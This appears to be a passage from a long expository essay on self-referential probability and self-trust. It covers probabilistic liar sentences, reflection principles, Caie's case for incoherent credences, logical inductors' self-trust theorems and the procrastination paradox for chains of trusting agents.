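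Every coherent assignment that is certain of R makes this mistake. If P('A') were below 1, inner reflection would make P certain of that, and hence of A, so P('A') would be 1, a contradiction. R therefore implies P('A') = 1, and hence ¬A. An assignment that is certain of R thus gives A probability 0 while being certain that it gives A probability 1. An agent with these beliefs is wrong about its own probabilities, despite having full confidence in its self-knowledge.

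### Principles with room for error

The exact inner principle fails because of values that lie infinitesimally close to an endpoint. One reader of the forum post therefore proposed a version with some slack. For a fixed ε > 0, P would be certain of each statement of the form

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a−ε < P('φ') < b+ε') = 1.

A reply showed that something very similar already follows from outer reflection, with "= 1" at the end replaced by "> 1−ε". If P were not certain of one of these weakened statements, it would give positive probability to both a < P('φ') < b and P('a−ε < P('φ') < b+ε') ≤ 1−ε holding. By the converse form of outer reflection, P(φ) would then lie between a and b, possibly at an endpoint. It would therefore lie strictly between a−ε and b+ε, so by outer reflection P would be certain that P('φ') does too. By outer reflection again, P would be certain that this last statement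 has probability above 1−ε, which contradicts the supposition.

For λ, the weakened statement says that if P('λ') < 0.9, then P assigns probability greater than 1−ε to the statement that P('λ') < 0.9+ε. Unlike the exact version, this is harmless. The proof needs "> 1−ε" rather than "= 1" because outer reflection never guarantees that the symbol P takes the exact value 1.

This makes P certain of each weakened statement separately. According to the reply, P would ideally be certain of the general statement, for all φ, a and b at once. Certainty about every instance does not guarantee this.

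The discussion did not settle whether some assignment could be certain of the general statement. The person who wrote the same reply recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible when ε is small enough, but did not recall the details. A further comment outlined how to construct a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function without an approximate fixed point. Its writer asked for someone to check the idea and write it up, and warned that the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

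A Lipschitz function stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. It has an approximate fixed point if, for every positive distance, it moves some point by less than that distance. A continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself always has an exact fixed point, so the probability of one sentence is not enough for the construction. With infinitely many numbers, a Lipschitz function may not have even an approximate fixed point. One example is defined on the sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1 that tend to 0. It sends each sequence to 1, 2x₁, 2x₂, …, replacing anything above 1 with 1. This function is Lipschitz because it at most doubles distances. If it moved every entry of some sequence by less than one half, x₁ would have to be above one half. The second entry of the new sequence would then be 1, so x₂ would also have to be above one half, and so on for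 every entry. But then the original sequence would not tend to 0, so the function always moves some entry by at least one half.

A general reflection principle covers infinitely many sentences, so a function of this kind might contradict the principle without contradicting any single instance of it. The example does not carry over directly, because the probabilities of a sequence of sentences need not tend to 0. Nobody in the discussion wrote down a function that would work.

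Another suggestion was to let ε depend on φ, so that some sentences have a smaller error than others. The reply was that this might work, but only with a suitable rule for choosing ε, and that no good rule was known.

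## What should a rational agent give up when a sentence is about its own credence?

Philosophers reached the same conflict by asking what credences, or degrees of belief, a rational agent should have when those credences affect what is true. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice can't pretend. She will therefore be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be is below one half. If she knows this, "Alice will get the promotion" behaves like the liar sentence λ, for which λ ↔ P('λ') < 0.5.

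Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued that a rational agent in Alice's position should never come to believe the equivalence, because she would then regard her own opinion as a guide to what is false. Campbell-Moore points out that this does not help with λ. Arithmetic proves the equivalence in that case, so anyone who accepts arithmetic must accept it too.

### Caie's case for incoherence

Michael Caie concluded in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that an agent facing a sentence about its own credence can be rational without being coherent. One of his arguments needs only a weak form of introspection, which Schechter spells out in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. If a rational agent's credence in a sentence is at least one half, the agent should be able to be more than 50% confident of that, and the same holds if its credence is below one half.

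No coherent agent can be more than 50% confident of the correct side of the threshold for λ, because that confidence would put P(λ) on the other side. Exact self-knowledge fails for the same reason. Christiano's assignment, which gives up exact introspection, only just fails, since it has P(λ) = 0.5 and gives exactly 0.5 to each side of the threshold.

Caie also attacked the usual arguments for coherence. In one of them, inaccuracy is the average squared distance of an agent's credences from the truth, counting truths as 1 and falsehoods as 0. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate however the world turns out. Caie objected that this comparison includes worlds that cannot occur if the agent has the credences being scored. He proposed scoring each set of credences only in the world where the agent holds them.

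Suppose we score credences in λ and ¬λ this way. A credence of 0.5 in λ makes λ false, so the best credence in ¬λ is 1. The errors are then 0.5 and 0, and the average squared error is 0.125. A higher credence in λ increases the error, and a lower one makes λ true, so the error is above 0.5. A coherent agent does best with a credence of 0.5 in both sentences, for an average squared error of 0.25. Caie's criterion therefore requires credences that add up to 1.5.

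The betting argument does not support coherence here either. Normally, only an incoherent agent accepts bets that are bound to lose. Now suppose an agent will buy or sell, at a price equal to its credence in λ, a ticket that pays 1 if λ is true. If its credence is at least 0.5, it pays at least 0.5 for a worthless ticket. If its credence is lower, it sells the ticket for less than 0.5 and has to pay out 1. Either way, it loses at least 0.5.

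Caie's agent gives up coherence and, in this case, keeps its self-knowledge. It is correctly certain that its credence in λ is at least 0.5. But it cannot use this knowledge, since it is certain that λ is false and still gives λ a credence of 0.5.

### Does giving up coherence save introspection?

Campbell-Moore's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015) argues that coherence does not cause the failure of introspection. In an example from her thesis, δ is equivalent to P('δ') ≤ 0.5. Caie's criterion picks a credence of 0.5, which makes δ true with an error of 0.5, because any higher credence makes δ false with a larger error. The agent's credence in δ is then at most 0.5, but the agent has a credence of only 0.5 that this is so. Even the weak principle in Caie's first argument requires a higher credence. An agent that abandons coherence to keep introspection can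 therefore lose introspection anyway.

The criterion has other odd results. A sentence that is true exactly if its credence lies between −0.25 and 0.5 should get credence −0.25, unless we rule out negative credences in advance. Benja Fallenstein noticed that the agent should also give different credences to λ and to a trivially equivalent sentence, such as "λ and 0 = 0". λ gets 0.5, which makes both sentences false, so the other sentence gets 0.

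The recommendation also depends on how we measure error. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if either its own credence is at most 0.5, or its own credence is at most 0.6 and its negation has credence at least 0.2. The two candidates are credence 0.5 in the sentence and 0 in its negation, or 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation. Both make the sentence true. The second has the lower total squared error, 0.20 against 0.25, but the higher total absolute error, 0.6 against 0.5. The total absolute error is also the agent's guaranteed loss on unit bets, so minimising squared error conflicts with minimising betting losses.

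Caie could answer some of this by requiring credences between 0 and 1 and fixing one measure of error. Campbell-Moore objects that considerations of accuracy would then no longer justify those requirements. The case of δ is harder to answer because Caie's two arguments conflict there.

Her own proposal follows Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who hold that credences should be judged by how well they fit the world, not by whether they make the world fit them. An agent should therefore assess alternative credences by how accurate they are in the actual world, where it still has its current credences. If its credence in λ is one third, λ is true, so the most accurate credence is 1. But once the agent moves to 1, λ is false and the most accurate credence is 0, which makes λ true again once adopted. Her reply defends coherence against Caie, but it doesn't identify a credence in λ that the agent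 could keep.

Letting the agent estimate accuracy by its own probabilities doesn't help either. Any coherent assignment is then acceptable by its own estimate, even if it is wrong about the agent's own credences. Campbell-Moore gives the example of Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails but also certain that her credence in heads is 1.

She suggests that the agent's betting prices should differ from its credences. If its credence in λ is 0 and it knows this, it can work out that λ is true and should pay up to 1 for the ticket. This avoids the loss, but the agent no longer acts directly on its probabilities.

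### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives up the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. Her construction extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences become true or false in stages and some never become either. In each possible world, an agent assigns weights to all the worlds. Sentences that involve neither truth nor probability are true or false from the start. "φ has probability at least r" becomes true at a world once the agent there gives a total weight of at least r to the worlds where φ is already true, and false once the agent gives a total weight of more than 1−r to the worlds where φ is already false.

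For example, someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The first stage settles the colour of the ball in each world. The next settles that blue has probability one half, and the one after that settles that the agent is certain of this. No stage settles λ, because we would first have to settle whether its probability is below 0.5, and that depends on λ.

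The lower probability of a sentence is the weight of the worlds where it is true, and its upper probability is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is false. Both are one half for "the ball is blue", but for λ the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1.

Campbell-Moore restates introspection using the word "true": if it is true that φ has probability at least r, the agent is certain of it, and if it is false, the agent is certain that it is false. This principle holds if the agent gives all its weight to worlds where it assigns the same weights. It puts no constraint on λ, because the claim about λ's probability is never settled as true or false. Unlike Christiano's probabilities, these can also be countably additive over the ordinary natural numbers.

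The drawback is that "λ or ¬λ" also stays unsettled, so a logical truth has lower probability 0. For settled sentences, an agent that knows its own weights keeps the earlier guarantee, now with exact thresholds. If φ is settled, the conditional "if I am at least 90% confident of φ, then φ" has probability at least 0.9. If φ is a liar sentence with threshold 0.9, the conditional has lower probability 0. The statement that the conditional holds for all φ includes this case, so that statement never becomes true.

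A variant in her thesis keeps coherence by representing the agent's beliefs as a set of coherent assignments. The set is stable if the assignments that come out most accurate under its members are again its members. For example, one assignment might give λ probability 0 and another might give it 1. Under the first, λ is true, so the second is most accurate. Under the second, λ is false, so the first is most accurate. Neither is stable alone, but the pair is, and both members give "λ or ¬λ" probability 1. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) defends the related view that a rational agent should suspend judgement about the probabilistic liar. On either view, an agent that has to act on λ needs a further rule for deciding without a single probability.

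### Axioms without introspection

Cieśliński and colleagues keep classical logic, coherence and single-valued probabilities. They also keep Necessitation, so they cannot add exact introspection about certainty as an axiom. They cannot add it for uncertainty either, because the principle "if φ has probability below 1, then it is certain that φ has probability below 1" is inconsistent with their theory.

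Adding the converse, "if it is certain that φ has probability below 1, then φ has probability below 1", also makes the theory inconsistent. Take the earlier sentence A, which is equivalent to P('A') < 1. If A were false, P('A') would be 1. The equivalent sentence P('A') < 1 would then also have probability 1, so by the new principle P('A') would be below 1. This contradiction proves A. By Necessitation, the theory then proves P('A') = 1, which refutes A. The theory can, however, consistently include "if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain".

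The theory offers much more for sentences that do not contain the symbol P. Its axioms state that such a sentence has probability 1 exactly if it is true, and they cover all instances of each formula at once. Suppose "action b achieves the goal" is a statement of this kind, about what certain programs will do. Then each instance has probability 0 or 1, and the theory proves a single statement covering every b: if b's success is at least 90% probable, b will succeed. The builder in the Löbian obstacle needed a statement of this general form.

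This P is right about every sentence of arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines it, and no program computes it. The guarantee fails if b's success depends on what later agents decide by consulting P, because the statement that b succeeds then contains P.

A second theory by Cieśliński and colleagues adds countable additivity. It is consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. They recommend the first theory for studying further principles.

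### Probability as frequency in a revision sequence

Another approach derives probabilities from the revision theory of truth. Hannes Leitgeb began it in 2012, and Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb developed it further in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2019). We start with any guess about which sentences are true and revise it repeatedly. At each new stage, "φ is true" holds exactly if φ held at the stage before. The ordinary liar sentence S, which is equivalent to "S is not true", therefore holds at every other stage. If a sentence's probability is the long-run share of stages at which it holds, S has probability one half.

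"φ is true" has the same record as φ, one stage late, and a delay of one stage doesn't affect the long-run share. So for every φ,

P(φ) = P('φ' is true).

Under this equation, the agent's confidence in a sentence always matches its confidence that the sentence is true, even when the agent is certain that one holds without the other. S and "S is true" each have probability one half but never hold at the same stage, so the statement that they are equivalent has probability 0. The equation also does not involve belief, so it gives no reason to think that what the agent confidently believes is true.

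Campbell-Moore extends the method to sentences about probability by interpreting P at each stage as the frequency with which each sentence has been true so far. When the frequency of λ is below 0.5, λ is true and its frequency rises; otherwise λ is false and its frequency falls. These changes get smaller at each stage, so the frequency converges to 0.5, which is also the value that outer reflection requires.

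For other sentences, the frequency never settles. Let D be equivalent to "P('D') is at most 0.4, or P('D') is between 0.4 and 0.6 and D is true". Once the frequency has dropped to 0.4, D holds until the frequency reaches 0.6, and then fails until it is back at 0.4. Each swing takes about half as many stages as have gone before, so the swings never stop. The construction can continue past all the finite stages, but at that point any value between 0.4 and 0.6 would be an acceptable probability for D. This approach keeps coherence and classical logic, but gives up the idea that there is a single correct assignment of probabilities.

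### Deferring to rational credence

Rational Reflection is the equation P(φ | P('φ') = p) = p, with P read as the credence that is rational for you. We have seen it fail for liar sentences, but Elga had a different objection: learning what your rational credence was is new evidence, and may give you reason to move away from it. Schechter shows that a paradox remains even if we keep only the case p = 0, where Elga's objection does not apply, since conditioning on something with positive probability cannot raise a credence above 0. For coherent credences, this case amounts to

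P(φ ∧ P('φ') = 0) = 0.

The principle rules out giving any credence to "φ, but the rational credence in φ is 0". Now take the sentence Z from earlier, equivalent to P('Z') = 0:

1. By the principle, P(Z ∧ P('Z') = 0) = 0.
2. The second half of the conjunction is equivalent to Z, so the whole is equivalent to Z ∧ Z, and hence to Z. Therefore P(Z) = 0.
3. This is equivalent to Z, so we have proved Z.
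4. A rational agent gives some credence to what we have proved, so P(Z) is not 0, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses neither the law of excluded middle nor proof by contradiction, which are often blamed for the liar paradox. Schechter concludes that we cannot just carry over a favourite solution to the liar, because every way out gives up something plausible about credence or logic. One could deny that Z has a rational credence, rank credences in a Tarskian hierarchy, or even deny that Z ∧ Z is equivalent to Z. Accepting the contradiction does not help, because a related argument gives every sentence credence 1. He thinks rejecting the principle comes close to giving up on rational reflection altogether.

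The paradox bears on self-trust. If we substitute ¬φ for φ, the principle makes a coherent agent certain that if φ has probability 1, then φ is true. The earlier clash between Factivity and Necessitation arose when a theory asserted this conditional, but here the agent's certainty of it is enough to produce the paradox. Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation, so they cannot add Schechter's principle to their theory. In Campbell-Moore's semantics, Z is never settled, so the first step of the paradox fails.

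Christiano's assignment satisfies the principle for every φ. If P(φ) = 0, the conjunction also has probability 0, and if P(φ) is positive, P gives probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') is positive. The argument fails at step 4, because P(Z) = 0 is a fact about P to which P gives probability 0. Schechter anticipates this escape and replies that defenders of reflection principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, so they should accept what follows from them. He adds that the argument needs only positive credence in the one instance it uses. If P gives probability 1 to the claim that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, it gives that instance probability 0, so an agent with these credences can satisfy even this weak principle only by being certain that it violates the principle for Z.

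## What kind of self-trust do logical inductors have?

No program can compute Christiano's assignment, and its probabilities never change, so it has no later, better-informed self to trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined a reasoner without these limitations, called a logical inductor. It is a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them day by day as it computes for longer. It comes to trust its later probabilities, except on sentences that depend on whether those probabilities are above or below a sharp threshold.

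### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

The inductor works alongside a deductive process, a program that lists more and more theorems of a base theory such as PA. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Pₙ(φ) is the probability the inductor gives φ on day n. We can treat it as the price at which the inductor has to buy and sell shares that pay 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false.

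A trader is a strategy that decides each day, from the prices so far, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is efficient if it can write down its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the inductor if these values, taken across all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

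For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the sentence appears on the list of theorems, the trader might be losing 0.5 a day. Once it appears, every share is worth 1, and the profit grows by 0.5 a day forever.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the inductor. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) describes it as a weak form of the betting argument for coherence. An agent would have to know every logical truth to avoid every set of bets that is bound to lose, since a bookmaker who knows a theorem the agent doesn't can profit from it. The criterion only rules out unlimited losses to an efficient opponent who takes a limited risk.

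Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion. Their program lists all efficient traders, gives each a budget that limits its losses, and combines them into one large trader, with weights that shrink along the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the inductor, so could the combined one. On day n, the program searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below 1, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the inductor.

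Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, but only if traders' orders change continuously with the prices. Without that condition, a trader could buy a liar sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 0.5" at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. If its orders have to change continuously, then at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it does neither. A commenter on Yuan's post explains that a trader cannot switch sides abruptly when a price passes 60%, but has to move from one side to the other over a small interval.

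The criterion forces the inductor to learn patterns. If a program can efficiently list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proof of φₙ appears on the list only long after day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these theorems too cheaply and wait for their proofs. The price of each sentence also converges, and the limiting prices, P∞, form a coherent assignment.

### What an inductor knows about its present beliefs

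Since the inductor is a program, PA can describe it without an added symbol. "Pₙ('φ') > 0.7" is a statement about the program's output, and PA can prove or refute it by carrying out the computation. The objection that nothing in Christiano's theorem makes P definable therefore doesn't apply here. PA also proves exactly which fraction Pₙ(φ) is, so there is no doubt about infinitesimal differences.

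On day n, however, the inductor may not yet know this fraction exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any efficiently written sequence of sentences, the inductor learns its own probabilities to within a small margin of error δₙ, which can shrink to 0 as n grows. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b and is more than δₙ from both, the inductor becomes nearly certain that Pₙ(φₙ) is in that range. If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range by more than δₙ, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is outside. This is a computable counterpart of outer reflection, with small errors instead of the infinitesimal ones in Christiano's assignment.

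Liar sentences again get the probability at their threshold. If χₙ is equivalent to Pₙ('χₙ') < 0.8 for every n, then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8. Each χₙ is either true or false, because its probability is either below 0.8 or not. But the probability ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which. As n grows, the share of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also returns arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often.

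### No expected change

To express trust in later beliefs, let m = f(n) be a day after n. The function f can be any rule for choosing the later day, provided that a program can work out f(n) in a time polynomial in f(n) itself. So m could be n + 1, n² + 1 or 4ⁿ, for example. For any efficiently written sequence of sentences φₙ,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ('φₙ')).

Here Eₙ is the expected value under the inductor's probabilities on day n, and ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows. The inductor's current probability for φₙ is therefore close to its expected value for the probability it will later give φₙ.

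Let φₙ be "the 2ⁿth decimal digit of π is even". If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.5. By day 4ⁿ the inductor has had time to compute the digit, so its probability for φₙ will be close to 0 or 1. On day n it gives these two outcomes about the same chance, so its expectation of that later probability is about 0.5.

The proof uses the inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities on the later day, m. On that day, its probability for φₙ nearly equals its expectation of that probability. Suppose that on infinitely many earlier days n, its probability for φₙ differed by a fixed margin from its expectation of the day-m probability. A trader could then buy whichever was cheaper, sell the other, and profit by reversing both trades on day m, when the prices nearly agree.

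An agent can satisfy this equation without trusting itself at all. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that expects to find out whether φ is true and then to give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. If its present probability for φ is 0.5, its expected later probability is also 0.5, even though it expects to become certain of φ only if φ is false.

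### A softened threshold

Trust would exclude this case if the agent's present probabilities obeyed

P_now(φ | P_later('φ') > p) ≥ p.

This has the same form as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's equation for trusting a successor, with a range in place of an exact value. Liar sentences about the later probabilities refute it in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1. If q is the later probability and δ is a positive number, then

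- w = 0 if q ≤ p,
- w = (q − p)/δ if p < q ≤ p + δ,
- w = 1 if q > p + δ.

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, a later probability of 0.9 gets weight 0, 0.905 gets 0.25, 0.91 gets 0.5, and anything from 0.92 upwards gets 1. Write 1(φₙ) for the number that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w),

where q is now Pₘ('φₙ') and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0. The threshold p and the width δ may change from day to day. Dividing by Eₙ(w), when it is not close to 0, gives a weighted version of the conditional probability. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later hold φₙ more than p likely, it would now give φₙ a probability of at least p.

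In the example of the digits of π with p = 0.95, the weight will be close to 1 if the digit is even and close to 0 if it is odd, so both Eₙ(w) and Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) are about 0.5. The theorem requires the second to be at least about 0.475, and it is. For the agent that expects to react insanely, the weight is 1 exactly when φ is false, so Eₙ(1(φ) × w) is 0 and the theorem rules this agent out.

The proof starts from the fact that q × w ≥ p × w, since w is 0 unless q is above p. By day m, the inductor's estimate of w is nearly exact, so its expectation of 1(φₙ) × w is close to q × w, and its expectation of p × w is close to p × w. The first expectation is therefore at least as large as the second, approximately, on day m. The same must hold on day n, or a trader could profit from the difference between the two days.

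A sharp cutoff, with the weight w jumping from 0 to 1 at p, would invalidate the second step. When q is very close to p, the inductor cannot determine even on day m whether q is above or below p, so its expectation of w could be far from the actual value.

### The liar sentence at one half

Let φₙ be equivalent to Pₘ('φₙ') < 0.5, so that φₙ means that the inductor's later probability for φₙ is below 0.5. For large n, the inductor's present and later probabilities for φₙ are both very close to 0.5.

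Under the sharp condition that the later probability is at least 0.5, trust fails as it did for a builder that learned its successor's exact probability. The condition is equivalent to ¬φₙ and has a probability of about 0.5 on day n, but the probability that both the condition and φₙ hold tends to 0. The probability of φₙ given the condition is therefore close to 0, but trust would require it to be at least 0.5.

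A softer condition can start slightly lower, with p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005. Its weight is 1 whenever the later probability is above 0.495, as it is for all large n. The condition then gives the inductor no new information, so φₙ keeps its probability of about 0.5, which is above 0.49. Trust therefore holds given that the later probability is close to 0.5, although it fails given that the later probability is exactly 0.5.

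We can also start the ramp at 0.5. If the weight w is positive, the later probability is above 0.5 and φₙ is false, so 1(φₙ) × w is always 0. The theorem then implies that Eₙ(w) tends to 0, which means the inductor expects its later probability to exceed 0.5 by at most a vanishing fraction of δ. The inequality holds here only because both sides tend to 0.

### What this adds to earlier forms of trust

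Christiano's assignment guarantees P(□_a φ → φ) ≥ 1−a only for its own present beliefs. A logical inductor has a similar bound for the beliefs it will have after computing for much longer. With p = 0.95, the theorem implies that the inductor assigns at most about 5% probability to φₙ being false while its later probability for φₙ is above 0.95+δ.

This comes much closer to what the builder in the Löbian obstacle needed. But the theorem is about the inductor's own program running for longer with the same deductive process, so it does not cover a successor that runs a different program. The 5% bound also applies to each sentence separately, so it does not rule out an error in at least one of many possible actions.

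### Belief in consistency

An inductor also has beliefs about the proof system behind it. Let Con(k) be the sentence "no proof in PA with k or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction". If PA is consistent, then for an inductor with PA as its base theory and any computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) tends to 1.

The function f can grow so fast that nobody could ever check all the proofs. The result holds because PA proves each of these sentences by going through the finitely many proofs of that length, and because a program can write the sentences down quickly. The inductor therefore learns to believe them long before the deductive process confirms them.

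The inductor gains the same confidence in any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. For example, an inductor over PA learns to trust ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent.

An algorithm that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would also pass this test. A logical inductor does better when a program can efficiently write down a sequence of inconsistent theories. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

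If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted statement that PA is consistent, and the limiting probability of every such undecided sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of an undecided sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, risking at most one dollar in total. Since PA never refutes the sentence, the shares might all pay out, and the possible profit would grow without limit. A similar trader who sells shares keeps the price from approaching 1.

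Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the limiting probability of consistency does not have to be high. The deductive process never produces evidence against non-standard numbers, and one of these could encode a "proof" of a contradiction.

### How this compares with Löb's theorem

PA proves every Con(k), so Löb's theorem does not prevent an inductor from believing these sentences. The theorem does limit the inductor's belief in □φ → φ, which says that if PA proves φ, by a proof of any length, then φ is true. The inductor's limiting probability for a sentence is 1 exactly when PA proves the sentence, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. An inductor over PA therefore gives □φ → φ a limiting probability of 1 if PA proves φ, and below 1 otherwise.

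This is still an advance on a proof-based agent, which cannot use an unproved conditional. The inductor can also assume that PA is consistent, because conditioning its probabilities on any sentence consistent with PA gives another logical inductor with that sentence added to its base theory. The plan to condition Christiano's assignment on its own reliability failed because that claim had probability 0, but here the consistency of PA has positive probability. Conditioning on it gives the inductor trust in PA's proofs, though the self-trust theorem holds with or without this step.

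The difference between bounded and unbounded statements matters in the game with the Explode move. The agent Aₙ quit because it could not prove that PA has no proof of "−10 is at least 1". Suppose Aₙ instead uses an inductor's probabilities from day n. If the next agent searches for proofs without any time limit, Aₙ's probability that PA contains such a proof tends to a positive number that may not be small, so continuing can still look like a mistake. If the next agent stops after a number of steps given by some computable function of n, the probability of an explosion tends to 0. But Aₙ can gain at most 2¹⁻ⁿ by continuing, so the probability would have to shrink at least that quickly to justify continuing, and the theorem gives no rate.

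### Guarantees without dates

Every result about self-trust here describes what happens as n grows, and none gives a bound on how large n must be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its probabilities on any finite number of days. For example, we could set the probability of every sentence to 0 on day 23. The logical induction criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the answer an agent will get if it consults an inductor on one particular day.

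They also prove that no computable rule can give a date by which the price of each theorem will have settled within a chosen distance of 1. Such a rule would let us decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem of PA, which no program can do. We would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a distance and a day, after the date the rule gives for that distance, on which the price of φ is more than that distance below 1. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search would succeed.

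*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, with an "abysmal" running time. The algorithm makes no decisions, even about which questions to think about, and the paper gives no guarantee that the algorithm's beliefs about what would follow from a false statement are reasonable. An agent comparing actions it will not take may need such beliefs, so trusting a later self's probabilities is not yet a reason to act on its choices. The paper describes the kind of self-trust that inductors achieve as subtle enough to deserve a paper of its own.

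The self-trust theorem has two further limits. It covers only sequences of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, one for each day, and it tells us very little about a single sentence. We can turn a single sentence φ into such a sequence by repeating it every day, but Pₙ(φ) and Pₘ(φ) converge to the same number anyway. The theorem is therefore much more informative about a series of similar questions, such as successive digits of π, than about a single decision to build one successor.

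The other limit concerns conclusions that the inductor hardly expects to reach. If Eₙ(w) tends to 0, both sides of the inequality tend to 0, so it holds whatever probability the inductor gives φₙ conditional on later becoming confident of φₙ. For example, if on day n the inductor gives a probability of 1/n to becoming confident of φₙ, the theorem allows it to give φₙ a probability of 0 conditional on that happening.

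## Why can a chain of mutually trusting agents put a task off for ever?

An agent that trusted its successors' proofs without restriction would escape the Löbian obstacle, but it could leave every task to its successors. If they trust their own successors in the same way, the tasks may never get done. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

Take an endless sequence of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one for each moment. They all want some agent to press a certain button, and they don't care when it happens. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it does nothing, and otherwise it presses the button itself. Agent n can reason as follows:

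1. The next agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it has found a proof that some agent after it will press.
3. Agent n trusts the next agent's proofs, so in that case some agent after it really will press.
4. Either way, some agent after agent n will press, so agent n need not.

Every agent can reason this way, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agents to a person who always plans to do some work later. They point out that the argument doesn't depend on how the agents work, as long as each trusts its successor's reasoning enough.

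One reader fairly objected that the reasoning has no base case. A proof by induction needs a starting point, such as an agent already known to press, but here each agent's conclusion rests on the next agent's. Even so, each step is valid given the trust in step 3, so an agent with that trust can still prove the conclusion.

### Theories that trust the next theory

If all the agents used one theory that trusted itself, Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent, and bad decisions would be unsurprising. Marcello Herreshoff avoided this inconsistency by constructing a consistent infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ proves, for every sentence φ, that if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ. But these theories prove some false sentences, and *Results from MIRI's December workshop* uses the button story to explain why.

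Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that this defect occurs in every computable infinite sequence of theories that extend PA and in which each theory proves the next one sound. Yudkowsky wrote up the theorem in 2013. All the theories in such a sequence have only non-standard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true, and a non-standard model contains extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. The ordinary numbers are therefore not a model of any of these theories, so each theory proves something false about them.

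To prove the theorem, let agent n use the theory Tₙ, and let Later(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". The diagonal lemma provides a formula Press with

Press(n) ↔ Tₙ does not prove Later(n).

The proof has three steps:

1. Tₙ proves Later(n), by the reasoning in the button story. If agent n+1 presses, Later(n) is true. If it doesn't, Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1). Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Later(n+1) is true, and Later(n) follows.
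2. For each particular m, PA can check the proof of Later(m) in Tₘ. PA therefore proves that agent m does not press.
3. Tₙ includes PA, so it proves separately that agent n+1 does not press, that agent n+2 does not press, and so on. But it also proves that some agent after agent n presses. In any model of Tₙ, the number of that agent must be non-standard.

The agents are waiting for a press that comes after every ordinary moment.

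This would not happen if the theories were sound. If Tₙ is sound and agent n does nothing, then Tₙ has proved Later(n), so Later(n) is true and some agent presses. If every agent instead uses ZFC, which does not prove in general that its own theorems are true, the argument for waiting fails at step 3. Agents in Fallenstein and Soares's version press unless they can justify waiting, so they press. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle could bring the paradox back.

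### How much trust causes the problem?

The proof uses trust only in Σ₂ sentences, which have the form "there is an m such that, for every k, …", where a computer can check the rest. Later(n) has this form because "agent m presses" means that no number codes a proof of Later(m) in Tₘ. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that if a program can list a sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next proves only true Σ₂ sentences, then some of those theories prove false Σ₂ sentences.

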